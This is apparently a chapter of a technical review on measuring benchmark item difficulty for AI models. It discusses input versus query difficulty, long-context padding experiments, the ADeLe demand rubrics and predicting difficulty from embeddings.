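The data came from 24 vision-language models answering about 1,000 questions from each of three benchmarks: MMMU, MathVista and SEED-Bench. To imitate a flawed benchmark, the researchers added as many spoiled questions as real ones by swapping images or texts between items. They then used the fitted parameters to select a tenth of the MMMU items. When they used the simpler version of the method, the models' ranking on the selected items had a rank correlation of 0.96 with their ranking on the original benchmark, compared with 0.77 for a random tenth and 0.50 for a selection based on ordinary item response theory.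 On a fourth benchmark, whose original questions may have been poor, the method did worse than the alternatives.

The split did not improve predictions of individual answers. The AUC was around 0.8 both with it and with ordinary item response theory. Its parts also need to be interpreted cautiously. They must all be zero or positive, so the formula can't represent an item that can be answered from either the image or the text alone. Such an item would need a negative cross-modal part, because the second source adds nothing. Many of the ability estimates are at their lower or upper limits. Claude 3.7 Sonnet has a text ability of 4.0 and a cross-modal ability of 0 on MMMU, but 2.0 and 3.1 on MathVista, so these numbers don't look like stable traits of the model.

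Uebayashi and colleagues also had nine crowd workers answer 200 questions per benchmark. On SEED-Bench, the cross-modal part had a rank correlation of 0.35 with how much people gained from having both sources. On the other two benchmarks, the correlations were about 0.1 and −0.15. But the workers were right only 23% of the time on MathVista, so their results there are weak evidence of what the questions require.

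Splitting an item by modality doesn't separate its input from its query. In one MMMU item, the text contains an 82-year-old patient's history and a question about which receptor a suitable drug would block, while the image holds a table of vital signs. Removing the text takes away the query and most of the input, leaving the model with only the vital signs and no indication of what to look for. An item that consists of a long contract and a question has no image, so all its difficulty would count as textual. To separate input from query in either case, evaluators would have to keep the patient or contract and change the question.

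### Predicting difficulty from one part of an item

Another approach is to predict an item's difficulty from only one of its parts and take the prediction's accuracy as a sign of how much that part matters. *Using Vision + Language Models to Predict Item Difficulty* (Khan, 2026) tried this on the chart questions from Verma and Fan's study. GPT-4.1-nano, a small language model, estimated the share of people who would answer each of 154 items correctly. Its average error was 0.338 from the question and answer options alone, 0.282 from the chart alone and 0.224 from both.

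The errors don't show that the chart matters more than the question, or that the combination matters most. If the items' true success rates were spread evenly between 0 and 1, guessing 0.5 for every item would give an average error of 0.25, which is better than using either part alone and only slightly worse than using both. Much of the error also seems to come from estimates that were too low or too high overall. Many of those based on text were near 0.25 and many of those based on charts were near 0.85 or 0.9, while people's average success on the five tests ranged from 41% to 78%. On 46 held-out items, the combined version had a mean squared error of 0.108, which is worse than the 0.083 that guessing 0.5 would give if the success rates were evenly spread. Six of those items got a default estimate of 0.5 because the software couldn't read their image files.

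Training on real difficulties gives much better predictions, but it then matters little which parts of the item the predictor uses. *Representing Visual Evidence for Item Difficulty Prediction* compares three kinds of predictor on 145 held-out mathematics items for school students. The best predictor that used only the text of the question and answers had a root mean square error of 0.517 logits. Adding a written description of any diagram gave 0.506, and using the original image with the text gave 0.497. These differences are too small to rank the three kinds of predictor with so few test items.

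Diagrams may still affect difficulty substantially, because only 55% of the items had visual content beyond the text, and the text of a geometry question may reveal a lot about its diagram. The best image-based predictor did depend on the image. Replacing the image with a blank one raised the error to 0.945, and replacing it with another item's image reduced the rank correlation with true difficulty from 0.785 to 0.112. But the image showed the whole item, including the question, so both replacements removed the input and the question together.

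Predicting difficulty from the input or the question alone therefore can't replace a crossed design. Either part can predict difficulty because it causes the difficulty, or because writers tend to pair hard questions with complicated pictures. If difficulty comes mainly from the combination of the two, both parts can predict it badly on their own.

### The same question in a longer or more cluttered input

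Long documents allow a cleaner experiment because evaluators can add text without changing the question or the passage that answers it. In *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, Du, Tian and colleagues (2025) inserted essays or blank space between the information a model needed and the question. When they extended 1,000 MMLU questions to 30,000 tokens (a token is a short piece of text, often part of a word), one small model, Llama-3.1-8B, could still recite the relevant material exactly for 970 of them, but its accuracy fell by 24.2%. A long input can therefore make a question harder even when the model can find the information it needs.

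Even the effect of adding blank space depended on both the task and the model. With 30,000 tokens of it, GPT-4o's score fell by 7.0 percentage points (about 0.5 logits) on school mathematics problems and 1.0 point (about 0.07 logits) on MMLU. Gemini's score on the mathematics problems rose by 6.2 points. Claude 3.5's score on MMLU fell by 67.6 points to well below random guessing, so it may have stopped giving answers in the expected form.

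Irrelevant text can also vary in kind. *Context-Length Robustness in Question Answering Models* (2026) describes a design that pads each passage with pieces of other passages from the same dataset, which are more distracting than blanks. *Context Poisoning as Extreme-Value Attention Interference in Long-Context Language Models* (2026) separates the effect of irrelevant content from that of length by keeping the input at 300 records, about 20,000 tokens, and changing only what the irrelevant records contain. All the models lost most accuracy when those records had the same format as the right one but described other entities. Entities that shared a surname with the right one were less of a problem for the two strongest models. In *A Controllable Examination for Long-Context Language Models* (2025), a higher density of distracting material lowered a Qwen model's performance when length and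 task were held fixed.

So "length" in an observational dataset may partly stand for clutter. Both are still properties of the input, and both can be measured for a fixed question. The results don't show whether their effects would be the same size for a different question.

### Different questions about inputs that grow

In *No More Free Lunch*, Singhal, Bertsch and colleagues (2026) sorted tasks by how fast the necessary work grows with the number of documents. To find out when a company was founded, one can check each document once, so 100 documents require 100 checks. Finding all contradictions among them may require checking every pair, or 4,950 checks. They trained a small model, Qwen3.5-4B, separately on each of 22 tasks and tested it on inputs of 2,000 to 32,000 tokens.

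| | 2,000 tokens | 32,000 tokens | Drop in points | Drop in logits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Work grows in proportion to the input (12 tasks) | 91.0% | 78.8% | 12.2 | 1.0 |
| Work grows faster, usually with its square (10 tasks) | 85.1% | 51.1% | 34.0 | 1.7 |

The drop is 2.8 times as large for the second group in percentage points, but only 1.7 times as large in logits. Part of the apparent interaction comes from the percentage scale, which compresses changes near 100%, but an interaction of about 0.7 logits remains. The logit figures are rough, because they treat average scores on different tasks as success rates, and the two groups contain different tasks and documents.

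*Recursive Language Models* (2025) reports the same order for GPT-5 without special training. The model performed well on long inputs when it had to find one fact. It began to fail at shorter lengths when the answer depended on nearly every line, and at even shorter lengths when the answer depended on pairs of lines.

How fast the work grows with the length of the input depends on the input's content as well as the question. One task in the suite of Singhal and colleagues asks which passages belong to the rarest topic. The work grows in proportion to the input's length if the number of topics stays fixed as documents are added, but roughly with the square of the length if new topics keep appearing. Finding what is missing from a copy of a text also takes only one pass if the two versions are in the same order, but many comparisons if the order differs.

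Agent evaluations can have this problem too. In *LOCA-bench* (2026), most models solved over 70% of tasks when the environment description had 8,000 tokens, but accuracy fell quickly as the description grew. The models did not read proportionally more in larger environments, so these may have been harder both because their descriptions were longer and because they required more exploration.

Changing the question while keeping the input and the answer the same isolates the question's effect more cleanly. In *Understanding Axes of Difficulty For Long Context Tasks Via PredicateLongBench*, Jain and Velingker (2026) hid a short run of words with certain properties in a list of about 128,000 tokens. They asked models to find either any run with those properties or all of them. Only one such run exists, so the right answer is the same, but the second version requires the model to rule out the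 rest of the list. Most models were much less accurate on the second version, though Claude Opus 4.6 was more accurate.

They also changed the input by adding decoys, which are runs that almost have the right properties. In this task, they used decoys only with the harder question, which asks for all runs. The experiment therefore measures the effect of changing the question without decoys and the effect of adding decoys to the harder question, but it can't show whether the two effects interact. A second task, about runs of words in alphabetical order, uses decoys with the easier question, which asks for a run of a given length, but not with the harder one, which asks for the longest run. In either task, one more set of 100 lists would have supplied the missing combination.

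### Features that belong to both

In *Beyond Context Length*, Qin, Barker and colleagues (2026) come closest to an explanatory model of difficulty for long documents. They collected 6,550 questions from 17 sources, with inputs of 32,000 to 256,000 tokens. They then regressed the scores of four models on input length, the share of the document that a question requires (scope), how widely that material is scattered (dispersion), and how many reasoning steps depend on one another (depth). The table shows how much the average score changes when a feature rises from the 25th to the 75th percentile within a source.

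| Feature | Change in score, percentage points |
|---|---|
| Scope | −2.1 |
| Length | −1.7 |
| Depth | −1.6 |
| Dispersion | −1.1 |

Length interacted only modestly with the other features. The same increase in length lowered scores by about 0.9 points more when the relevant material was broad than when it was narrow, and by about the same extra amount when it was scattered. For depth, the extra drop was 0.7 points, with an interval that included zero. When Qin and colleagues sorted the questions into nine groups by scope and dispersion, the additive model's predictions were within 1 point of the observed score in eight of them.

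This is weaker evidence against large interactions than it appears, because scope and dispersion depend on the document and the question together. They describe which parts of the document the question requires. If one question about a contract concerns a single clause and another concerns all of them, the scope changes while the contract stays the same. A regression that uses such features can therefore include an interaction between document and question without a separate interaction term.

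In the two-by-two example, suppose the short document has 10 records and the long one has 100. Lookup requires one record from either document, while aggregation requires all of them. Difficulty is then exactly −1, plus 1 if the document is long, plus 1.5 for each tenfold increase in the number of records required. This gives −1.0 for lookup and 0.5 for aggregation in the short document, and 0.0 and 3.0 in the long one, with no interaction left. The model fits well and accounts for the difficulty of aggregation over the long document, but it no longer divides difficulty into an input part and a query part, because the number of records required depends on both.

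Depth can also be the length of a chain of relations in the input. In *GraphNIAH*, Tran and Saparov (2026) asked models whether a chain of citations described in the input connects two scientific papers. The question is worded the same whether the chain contains 2 papers or 32. At 16 and 32 papers, the GPT-5.6 and Qwen3.5 models did no better than guessing, mostly because they answered "no". The kind of irrelevant text around the citations made no reliable difference.

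Observational studies also have to separate the effects of features that rise together. *ProgramDistill* (2026) tests coding agents on repairs that depend on one another. As the number of dependent levels rose from one to eight, success fell from 83.4% to 23.1%, and the median prompt grew from 47,500 to 107,500 tokens. Length is unlikely to explain most of the fall, because prompts grew little after level four while success kept dropping, and tasks with more levels were harder even among runs with similar prompt lengths. This comparison isolates length less well than padding a fixed question does, because an agent's own actions affect the length of its prompts.

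The study by Qin and colleagues may also have underestimated the interactions, which it found to be small. Two language models coded the depth of each question and agreed exactly in only 66% of cases, and coding errors usually bias estimated effects toward zero.

### When the split is meaningful

Difficulty from the input is easiest to separate from difficulty from the question when the question requires only a small, fixed part of the input. *Diagnosing Evidence Utilization in Long-Context and Retrieval-Augmented Language Models* (Xia, 2026) proposes giving a model the same questions with no evidence, with only the relevant passages, with passages chosen by a search system, and with the full document. If a model answers 20% of the questions without evidence, 80% with the relevant passages and 60% with the full document, then with the full document it keeps (60 − 20)/(80 − 20), or two thirds,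 of the possible benefit of the evidence. In logits, the rest of the document adds about 1.0 to the difficulty of these questions. This added difficulty clearly comes from the input, because evaluators could remove it without changing the question or the evidence.

For an aggregation question, the whole document is relevant, so the second and fourth conditions are identical and there is no irrelevant input whose effect one could measure. Shortening the document would also reduce the number of values to combine. The interaction between input and question dominates in such cases, and evaluators should report the difficulty of each combination, or use a relational feature such as the number of records required, instead of stating how much difficulty comes from the input. Many requests to fix a software repository are probably mixed in this way. Even the language of a prompt, which seems easier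 to treat as a separate input, needs more than one weight per language, because the order of item difficulties changed between languages in the study by Dhar and colleagues.

Checking for an interaction requires more items than estimating the average effects. With I items divided evenly among four cells, the standard error is about 2σ/√I for an average effect and 4σ/√I for the interaction, where σ is the standard deviation of the item residuals. If σ is 1 logit, an average effect of 0.5 logits equals two standard errors with 64 items, but an interaction of the same size requires 256. Asking both kinds of question about the same documents reduces the number of items needed somewhat, because whatever makes a document unusually hard for both questions cancels out.

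## How well can features predict the difficulty of items that no model has yet answered?

Evaluators often need to estimate an item's difficulty before any model has attempted it. They may want to pick 200 useful questions from 10,000 drafts, or decide whether to trust a model with a kind of task it has never done. Without responses, they have to base the estimate on the item's content. They can describe that content with named features that people can interpret, such as how much logical reasoning the item requires, or with an embedding, which is a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers that a neural network computes from the text. Nobody can interpret the individual numbers, but together they may capture information that the named features leave out.

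### Rating what each item demands

ADeLe, short for annotated demand levels, is an unusually detailed system of named features. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* introduced it as a preprint in March 2025, and *Nature* published a revised version in April 2026. ADeLe has 18 rubrics, each describing one demand and defining levels from 0 (none) to 5+ (very high), with three example items per level. Eleven rubrics cover abilities such as logical reasoning and verbal comprehension, and five cover kinds of knowledge. The other two cover atypicality, which is how unlikely the item is to have appeared in textbooks or on the internet, and volume, which rises with the logarithm of the time a competent person would need.

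In a well-known puzzle, Sally leaves a marble in a basket and Anne moves it to a box while Sally is away. Working out where Sally will look might require level 4 social cognition, because the reader must track Sally's false belief, but level 0 quantitative reasoning.

A nineteenth rating, unguessability, is the percentage of guesses that would be wrong. A question with four options gets 75, and a good open-ended question gets close to 100.

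The researchers wanted level 3 to mean about the same in every rubric. As a rule of thumb, they assumed that roughly one person in 10 could solve an item at level 2, one in 100 at level 3, and so on. For the knowledge rubrics, the levels correspond roughly to stages of education, from elementary to graduate school. *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (2026) tries to replace this rule with data. It takes items that people have answered, estimates what share of the world's population would get them right, and converts that share into a level. But the people who answered are not a representative sample of the world's population, so the paper relies partly on a language model to adjust for the difference, and language models' estimates of how hard items are for people are often wrong. It is therefore still mostly an assumption that a step from 2 to 3 in logic equals a step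 from 2 to 3 in chemistry.

GPT-4o rated each item on each rubric, reasoning step by step before giving a whole number from 0 to 5. To check these ratings, five of the researchers rated 50 items per rubric, with three people on each item. They discussed any item on which their ratings differed by two levels or more, and settled smaller differences by majority vote. Agreement averaged 0.83 among the people before discussion and 0.86 between GPT-4o and their consensus, on an index where 1 is perfect and 0 is what random ratings would give.

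These values are easier to reach than they may seem, because two raters who differ by exactly one level on every item of a six-level scale still score about 0.83 under the usual formula. GPT-4o also made larger errors. The supplement to the *Nature* version of *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* lists a question about the results of fertilization that people rated as needing no applied science and GPT-4o rated at level 4. When GPT-4o was off by two levels or more on an item's highest demand, it always rated the item too high. Shuffling the answer options of 200 multiple-choice questions also changed some of its ratings, though the agreement between its old and new ratings was 0.92.

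The items came from 63 tasks in 20 benchmarks, including MMLU-Pro, olympiad mathematics, law school admission tests and chemistry questions. The researchers took up to 500 items per task, almost 22,000 in total. They dropped items that GPT-4o considered inaccurate, subjective or ambiguous, and items on which two AI graders disagreed or were unsure about GPT-4o's answer. That left 16,108 items and 289,944 demand ratings. Fifteen language models then answered all the items. The weakest, Babbage-002, got 10% right, and the strongest, OpenAI's o1, which is well behind the best models of late 2026, got 84%.

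### Input, query or neither

GPT-4o rates each item as a whole, without separating the material from the question about it. The definitions of the rubrics still allow a rough sorting:

| Where the demand comes from | Ratings |
|---|---|
| Mostly the input | Verbal comprehension |
| Mostly the query | Verbal expression, logical reasoning, quantitative reasoning, critical thinking, unguessability |
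| Input and query together | Attention and scan, identifying relevant information, abstraction, social cognition, spatial reasoning, volume |
| Neither | The five kinds of knowledge, knowing the limits of one's knowledge, atypicality |

Attention and scan, for example, concerns finding particular elements in a stream of information. The difficulty depends on the length of the stream and on what one has to find. Volume includes the time to read the material and the time to work out the answer.

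Knowledge is in the last row because neither the material nor the operation supplies it. Pasting the right textbook page into the prompt would lower the demand for knowledge and might raise the demand for comprehension. Atypicality depends on what exists outside the item, so an item that is unique today becomes more typical once a website copies it, even though its wording stays the same.

More than a third of ADeLe's ratings therefore fit neither input difficulty nor query difficulty. The sorting also shows that ADeLe barely covers difficult inputs. Its first version is limited to text, and most of its benchmarks are made up of fairly short questions, so we can learn little from it about crowded charts or large repositories.

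### From ratings to ability profiles

To measure a model's ability on each demand separately, the researchers kept only the items on which no other demand had a higher level. Otherwise, a model might fail an item at level 2 in logical reasoning because the item also requires level 5 in chemistry. They then fitted an S-shaped curve to the model's success rate at each level and took the area under the curve as its ability on that demand. This is usually close to the level at which the model has a 50% chance of success.

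For knowledge of the natural sciences, 3,785 items met this condition. Llama-3.1-405B answered 62% of them correctly, and its ability was 4.3. Adding thousands of copies of the level-5 items would lower its average score, the kind benchmarks ordinarily report, to below 40%, but its ability would stay the same because its success rate at each level would not change.

The profiles don't fully isolate each ability. An item that counts toward the logic curve at level 4 may also have level 4 in abstraction and volume, while one that counts at level 2 has nothing above 2. The logic curve therefore includes the effect of everything that tends to increase along with logic. Abilities above 5 are extrapolations that depend on the shape of the curve and on an assumed success rate of zero at an imaginary level 20.

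Some differences between models are still large enough to be informative. Abilities in the knowledge rubrics depended mostly on model size. Models trained to reason at length before answering did better at logical and quantitative reasoning, identifying relevant information, and social cognition, although only around 300 items support the social cognition finding. In both the Llama and distilled DeepSeek families, the largest model was only slightly better than the second-largest in most abilities.

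An LLTM with these ratings as its Q-matrix would estimate one weight per demand from all 15 models together. ADeLe estimates no such weights and gives items no single difficulty. It estimates 18 abilities for each model from that model's responses alone, on a scale fixed by the rubrics. A model's profile therefore stays the same when other models are added, which avoids the problems that near-copies and changing populations cause for Rasch difficulties. But ADeLe provides no common estimate of how many logits a level of logic adds, and no item residual to show that a question is unusually hard for its ratings.

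### Predicting success on new items

The researchers trained a separate random forest for each model to predict from the 19 ratings whether the model will answer an item correctly. They compared these with two predictors that learn from the item's text. The first uses GloVe, a method from 2014 that assigns each word a fixed list of numbers. It averages these lists over the words in an item and gives the result to another random forest. The second is Llama-3.1-8B, a language model that the researchers fine-tuned to predict success from the full text.

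They tested all three in increasingly difficult ways, holding out random items, then whole tasks, and finally whole benchmarks. The table shows the AUC for each, averaged over the 15 models with more weight on the more accurate ones. The figures for GloVe and the fine-tuned model come from the preprint, and the others come from the supplement to the *Nature* version. Where both versions give a figure, the two figures differ by at most 0.002.

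| Predictor | New items | New tasks | New benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19 ratings, random forest | 0.838 | 0.811 | 0.747 |
| 19 ratings, logistic regression | 0.801 | 0.781 | 0.710 |
| Six of the ratings, random forest | 0.811 | 0.784 | 0.742 |
| One rating of overall difficulty | 0.729 | 0.704 | 0.699 |
| GloVe embeddings | 0.805 | 0.740 | 0.480 |
| Fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B | 0.840 | 0.788 | 0.692 |

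Each AUC is computed for a single model, so knowing only that model's overall ability would give exactly 0.5. On new items from familiar tasks, a random forest using 19 readable ratings of each item predicts success as well as a fine-tuned language model. The forest took four seconds to train, while fine-tuning the language model took 300 GPU hours. On new benchmarks, the forest's AUC is higher by about 0.055.

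GloVe's AUC on new benchmarks was 0.480, worse than the 0.5 expected from guessing, and for GPT-4o it was 0.398. The test design may partly explain this. Holding out a hard benchmark raises the average success rate in the training data, so a predictor that has learned nothing useful will tend to predict more success on hard benchmarks than on easy ones. If the AUC pools predictions from several held-out benchmarks, this pushes it below 0.5.

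The researchers also checked calibration, meaning whether items with a predicted success rate of 70% are answered correctly about 70% of the time. They sorted the predictions into ten equal ranges and averaged the gap between predicted and actual success. With the ratings, the average gap was about 1 percentage point on new items, 2 on new tasks and 4 on new benchmarks. The fine-tuned model's gaps were 4, 8 and 12 points. Good calibration alone doesn't show that a method can tell easy items from hard ones, because always predicting a model's average success rate is also well calibrated on familiar tasks. But small gaps on new benchmarks help people decide whether a model is reliable enough for a job.

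It is less clear how far these results apply to items within one benchmark. Suppose a model succeeds on 90% of one benchmark and 30% of another of the same size. A predictor that knows only which benchmark an item comes from would have an AUC of 0.81, even though it cannot distinguish any two items from the same benchmark. The ratings could reach a high AUC in a similar way, by separating olympiad problems from easier questions about dates. That is useful for deciding where to use a model, but someone looking for the hardest tenth of a set of olympiad problems would need to know the AUC within each benchmark.

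The researchers also had GPT-4o rate each item's overall difficulty from 1 to 5, without a rubric. On new benchmarks, this single rating predicted success slightly better than the fine-tuned model did, and it achieved most of the improvement over guessing that the full set of ratings did. Giving GPT-4o a general rubric for difficulty lowered the AUC from 0.699 to 0.660. Xiong and colleagues found a similar result when they gave language models rubrics for medical questions. Much of ADeLe's ability to predict success may therefore come from GPT-4o's general assessment of difficulty. The 18 rubrics predict success better than the single rating, but their main advantage is that they can suggest why an item is hard.

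GPT-4o, which rated the items, was also the model whose successes were easiest to predict. It was still the most predictable when DeepSeek-V3 rated the items instead, and the AUC on new items was almost the same, at 0.835. These results, reported in the supplement, are good evidence that GPT-4o was not rating items according to what it can do itself. Its predictability more likely comes partly from the earlier filtering, which removed items whose grading was unclear for GPT-4o's answers in particular.

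### Which ratings matter

The six ratings in the table were the most important for the random forests: knowing the limits of one's knowledge, unguessability, knowledge of formal sciences, abstraction, logical reasoning and identifying relevant information. Using only these six lowered AUC by less than 0.03 on new items and by almost nothing on new benchmarks. None of the six depends mostly on the input, which fits a battery of mostly short questions but would probably not hold for a benchmark of long documents.

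The importance of each rating also varied between model families. Unguessability was the most important rating for Llama models. Volume was among the ten most important for Llama and OpenAI models, but not for the distilled DeepSeek models. A few ratings chosen because they work for one family may therefore predict difficulty less well for another.

A predictor using only atypicality, volume and unguessability had an AUC of 0.742 on new items. The researchers consider this a warning about benchmarks, since a model's familiarity with an item, the amount of work and the answer format predict much of the model's success without measuring the ability the benchmark is supposed to test. However, leaving out these three ratings lowered the AUC only from 0.838 to 0.827. The other ratings evidently contain most of the same information, so we cannot tell from these results how much of the difficulty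 is due to the three.

In the preprint's results for new benchmarks, predictions were worst for o1, the kind of strong model for which they would matter most today. The AUC was 0.710 for o1, compared with 0.826 for GPT-4o. The researchers attribute this partly to a shortage of very hard items. o1 succeeded on most items even at level 5, which left few failures to learn from, and current models would leave even fewer. The researchers propose a second set of rubrics for items now rated 5+, which would extend the scale to 10 without changing the existing levels.

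### What benchmarks really demand

The ratings can describe a benchmark before any model has taken it, and the researchers use them to look for two problems. A benchmark lacks sensitivity if its items cover only a narrow range of the demand it is meant to test, and lacks specificity if its items also make substantial demands of other kinds. The Civil Service Examination benchmark, for example, is meant to test logical reasoning but also makes considerable demands of almost every other kind. TimeQA and TempReason, which test reasoning about time, cover only a narrow range of levels of that demand.

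The supplement applies this to a dispute over whether language models can reason. GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, requires only low levels of logical and quantitative reasoning, so a nearly perfect score on it is weak evidence of advanced reasoning. MATH500 is mostly at levels 2 and 3. GPQA's highest levels are in scientific knowledge, and its reasoning levels are mostly around 3, though researchers and companies often cite it as a test of reasoning. GPQA Diamond, its harder subset, requires more knowledge but if anything slightly less reasoning.

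OlymMATH shows how such a profile can explain a sudden drop in accuracy. A distilled DeepSeek model with 14 billion parameters scored 61.8% on the benchmark's easy half and 13.3% on its hard half. Many more items in the hard half reach level 4 in logical and quantitative reasoning. That level is close to this model's ability, where its chance of success falls most steeply as demands rise. A much stronger or weaker model could lose fewer than 10 points between the same two halves, so the large drop doesn't require any special failure of reasoning. But atypicality and volume also rise somewhat in the hard half, so the higher reasoning demands can't account for the whole drop.

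The argument is weaker for *The Illusion of Thinking*, a 2025 paper in which Shojaee and colleagues gave models puzzles such as the Tower of Hanoi. In that puzzle, the solver moves a stack of discs from one peg to another, and each extra disc roughly doubles the number of moves. Performance collapsed once there were enough discs, which many people took as evidence that the models could not reason. The ADeLe researchers reply that more discs mainly increase volume, while the levels of reasoning stay around 2 to 4.

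GPT-4o's ratings support that description of the puzzles, but they don't establish that the extra volume caused the failures. Whether volume is extraneous also depends on the purpose of the test. A test of logical insight should keep the number of moves low, but if a company needs a model to carry out 1,000 simple steps without a mistake, length is an essential part of the task.

### Learning difficulty from embeddings

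In *Reliable and Efficient Amortized Model-based Evaluation*, Truong and colleagues (2025) predict difficulty without any named features. Their data cover 172 language models and 217,268 questions from 22 datasets. They aim to make evaluation cheaper. Running a model on only a few hundred questions does this, but its average score then depends on how easy those questions are. Item response theory can correct for this if the difficulty of each question is known, but measuring difficulty normally requires responses from many models.

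They therefore trained a predictor that turns a question's embedding into a difficulty. "Amortized" means that the expense of collecting responses pays for one general function, which can then supply a difficulty for each new question at almost no cost. The formula resembles an LLTM:

β_i = f(e_i)

Here e_i is the embedding of question i, and f is a function fitted to the training data. If f is a weighted sum, this is an LLTM whose Q-matrix has one column for each number in the embedding. The weights have no useful interpretation because the columns don't correspond to named features. Unlike ADeLe, the method gives each question a single difficulty for all models, so that difficulty depends on which models supplied the responses.

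In the experiments, this approach was more reliable and efficient than the usual averaging over a subset. It can help even if individual predictions are fairly poor, though systematic errors on a new dataset do much more harm than large random ones. If the predicted difficulties have independent errors of about 1 logit, the errors mostly cancel over a 100-question test and shift a model's estimated ability by only about 0.1 logits. But if the predictor underestimates the difficulty of every question in a new dataset by 0.5 logits, the estimated ability will be about 0.5 logits too low, however many questions the model answers.

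Truong and colleagues also used the predictor to train a generator that takes a target difficulty and produces a question. This is useful for adaptive testing, which chooses each question according to how the model has done so far. Under the Rasch model, the information that a question provides about ability is P(1 − P), where P is the chance of success. It is 0.25 when difficulty equals ability and only about 0.045 when the question is 3 logits too easy, so one well-matched question provides more information than five of the easy ones. If the existing bank has no suitable question, the generator can try to supply one.

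A generated question has only a predicted difficulty until models have answered it. Training the generator against the predictor also rewards it for exploiting the predictor's mistakes. For example, it might learn to add long formulas that raise a problem's predicted difficulty but leave the problem easy. A question could also be hard only because it is ambiguous or its answer key is wrong. Evaluators would need to check the answers and test a sample of the questions on real models before relying on the difficulty targets.

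*JE-IRT* (September 2025) extends the idea by placing models and questions in one learned space. The direction of a question's embedding represents the topic, and the embedding's length represents the question's difficulty. A model's chance of answering correctly depends on how its embedding relates to the question's. A model can therefore be strong on one topic and weak on another, which a single ability score cannot represent. Adding a model requires fitting only one new embedding. The learned topics only partly match human subject categories, so someone still has to work out what each direction means.

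### Accuracy, readability and transfer

ADeLe's results seem to favor named features, but the comparison also involves different language models. GPT-4o produced the ratings, while the fine-tuned predictor was a much smaller Llama. The supplement makes a fairer comparison possible, because the researchers repeated the ratings with an instruction-tuned version of the same small Llama:

| How the small Llama was used | New items | New tasks | New benchmarks |
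|---|---|---|---|
| To rate the demands | 0.803 | 0.764 | 0.714 |
| To predict success directly, after fine-tuning | 0.840 | 0.788 | 0.692 |

When both methods use about the same language model, fine-tuning is clearly more accurate on familiar tasks and somewhat more accurate on new ones. The ratings are more accurate only on new benchmarks, by 0.022, so much of their larger lead in the main results comes from using GPT-4o. The ratings are still clearly better calibrated, with an average gap of about 4 percentage points on new benchmarks, compared with 12 for fine-tuning.

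Neither comparison includes a strong modern embedding. Averaging GloVe embeddings ignores word order, so "Anne saw that Sally moved it" and "Sally saw that Anne moved it" get the same embedding. This method's sharp drop in performance on new benchmarks is therefore weak evidence against the embeddings that Truong and colleagues or *JE-IRT* use.

More questions would not necessarily help a predictor transfer to a new dataset. Questions from one dataset share a format, a source and often a group of writers, and a predictor can exploit all three. The effective sample size for learning what transfers is therefore closer to the number of datasets than to the number of questions. Truong and colleagues used 217,268 questions from 22 datasets, and ADeLe has 16,108 questions from 20. The ADeLe researchers attribute part of their drop in accuracy to combinations of demands that the training benchmarks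 did not cover.

Predictions can also be hard to interpret even when the features are readable. Replacing the random forest with a logistic regression, whose weights people can inspect, lowered the AUC by 0.03 to 0.04. The researchers tried an even simpler formula, which converts each gap between a model's ability and an item's demand into a chance of success and then takes a kind of average. They illustrate the general idea with a model whose abilities are 1, 2, 4 and 2 and an item whose demands are 0, 4, 1 and 0. The model should fail the item because the second demand is two levels above the model's ability.

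The four chances in this example are 73%, 12%, 95% and 88%. Their ordinary average is 67%, because the three high values offset the low one. The setting that worked best in the researchers' tests gives more weight to the low value, but still predicts a 57% chance of success. With 18 demands, one serious shortfall would affect the prediction even less. On the whole battery, this transparent formula ranked items fairly well, with an AUC of 0.757, but it estimated the chance of success poorly, with predictions off by about 11 percentage points on average.

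Other papers have begun to use the ratings. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026), which measures AI systems' propensities as well as their abilities, describes each prompt by its 18 demand levels. *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* also uses the rubrics unchanged. These uses make the rubrics more influential, but they do not test the predictions again. A replication would apply the original rubrics to benchmarks and models from 2026 and compare the ratings with a current embedding on the same held-out benchmarks. It should also report the AUC within each benchmark.

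Evaluators can combine kinds of features by predicting difficulty from named demands first and then testing whether an embedding predicts the residuals on new benchmarks. If it does, the list of demands is missing something, and reading the items where the embedding corrects the prediction most might reveal what. Language models can also propose candidate features in words. Researchers have built similar predictors for agent tasks, where items include an environment as well as text. If evaluators only need a rough order of difficulty, the cheapest option may be good enough, which is to ask a strong language model for one overall rating of each item and check the ratings on a few hundred items that models have already answered.

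## Do the features cause the difficulty or only accompany it?

A feature causes difficulty if changing that feature, and nothing else, makes an item harder or easier. Accurate predictions are not enough to show this. Suppose the longer documents in a benchmark also contain more contradictory statements, and only the contradictions make models fail. Length will still predict difficulty, even on held-out items, if longer documents contain more contradictions there as well. A developer who shortened every document might remove only harmless sentences and leave the items just as hard.

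### Length and what comes with it

Liu (2026), in *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not*, studied nearly this situation. Five small language models had to recall a four-digit code, such as the code "of the river", from one sentence in a longer text. When the rest of the text was neutral filler, such as random words, Qwen2.5-1.5B was right at least 96% of the time, even at 32,000 tokens. When similar sentences about codes replaced the filler, its accuracy was 11% to 21% at lengths of 8,000 tokens or more.

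Most of the drop in accuracy came from sentences that gave a different code for the same thing. Among texts of up to 2,048 tokens, the models' accuracy was 97% to 100% without such a conflict and 25% to 52% with at least one. Liu drew the things at random from 51 nouns, so longer texts contained more conflicts, from an average of 0.8 at 512 tokens to 50.5 at 32,768. An analyst who had only these texts could easily attribute the drop to their length.

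These results come from one simple task and models with at most 3 billion parameters. *Understanding LLM Performance Degradation in Multi-Instance Processing* similarly reports that, in tasks with many instances, padding each instance from about 136 to 326 tokens barely changed performance. But in one of Liu's own tests, adding 4,096 tokens of blank space lowered a model's accuracy on MMLU from 59% to 36%.

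Experiments can be confounded too. Du and colleagues hid the added text from the model's attention to remove all distraction, but kept the question just as far from the evidence. Accuracy still fell by at least 7.9% at 30,000 tokens, which they took as evidence that length alone lowers accuracy. When Liu hid neutral filler the same way in the code task, Qwen2.5-1.5B's accuracy fell by 46 percentage points at 32,000 tokens, though the same filler did not reduce its accuracy when visible. Hiding the text leaves a long gap between positions, which models don't encounter in training, so the method may measure the effect of the gap as well as that of length.

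### Radicals and incidentals

In automatic item generation, a program produces many items from a template, and test designers need to know which changes affect difficulty. They call features meant to change difficulty radicals, and those meant not to change it incidentals. In the earlier logic puzzles, the number of carried results would be a radical and the characters' names would be incidentals. Items with the same radicals but different incidentals are called isomorphs and should be interchangeable in a test. Embretson's 1998 work on abstract reasoning supported this approach by showing that features built into an item can predict its difficulty.

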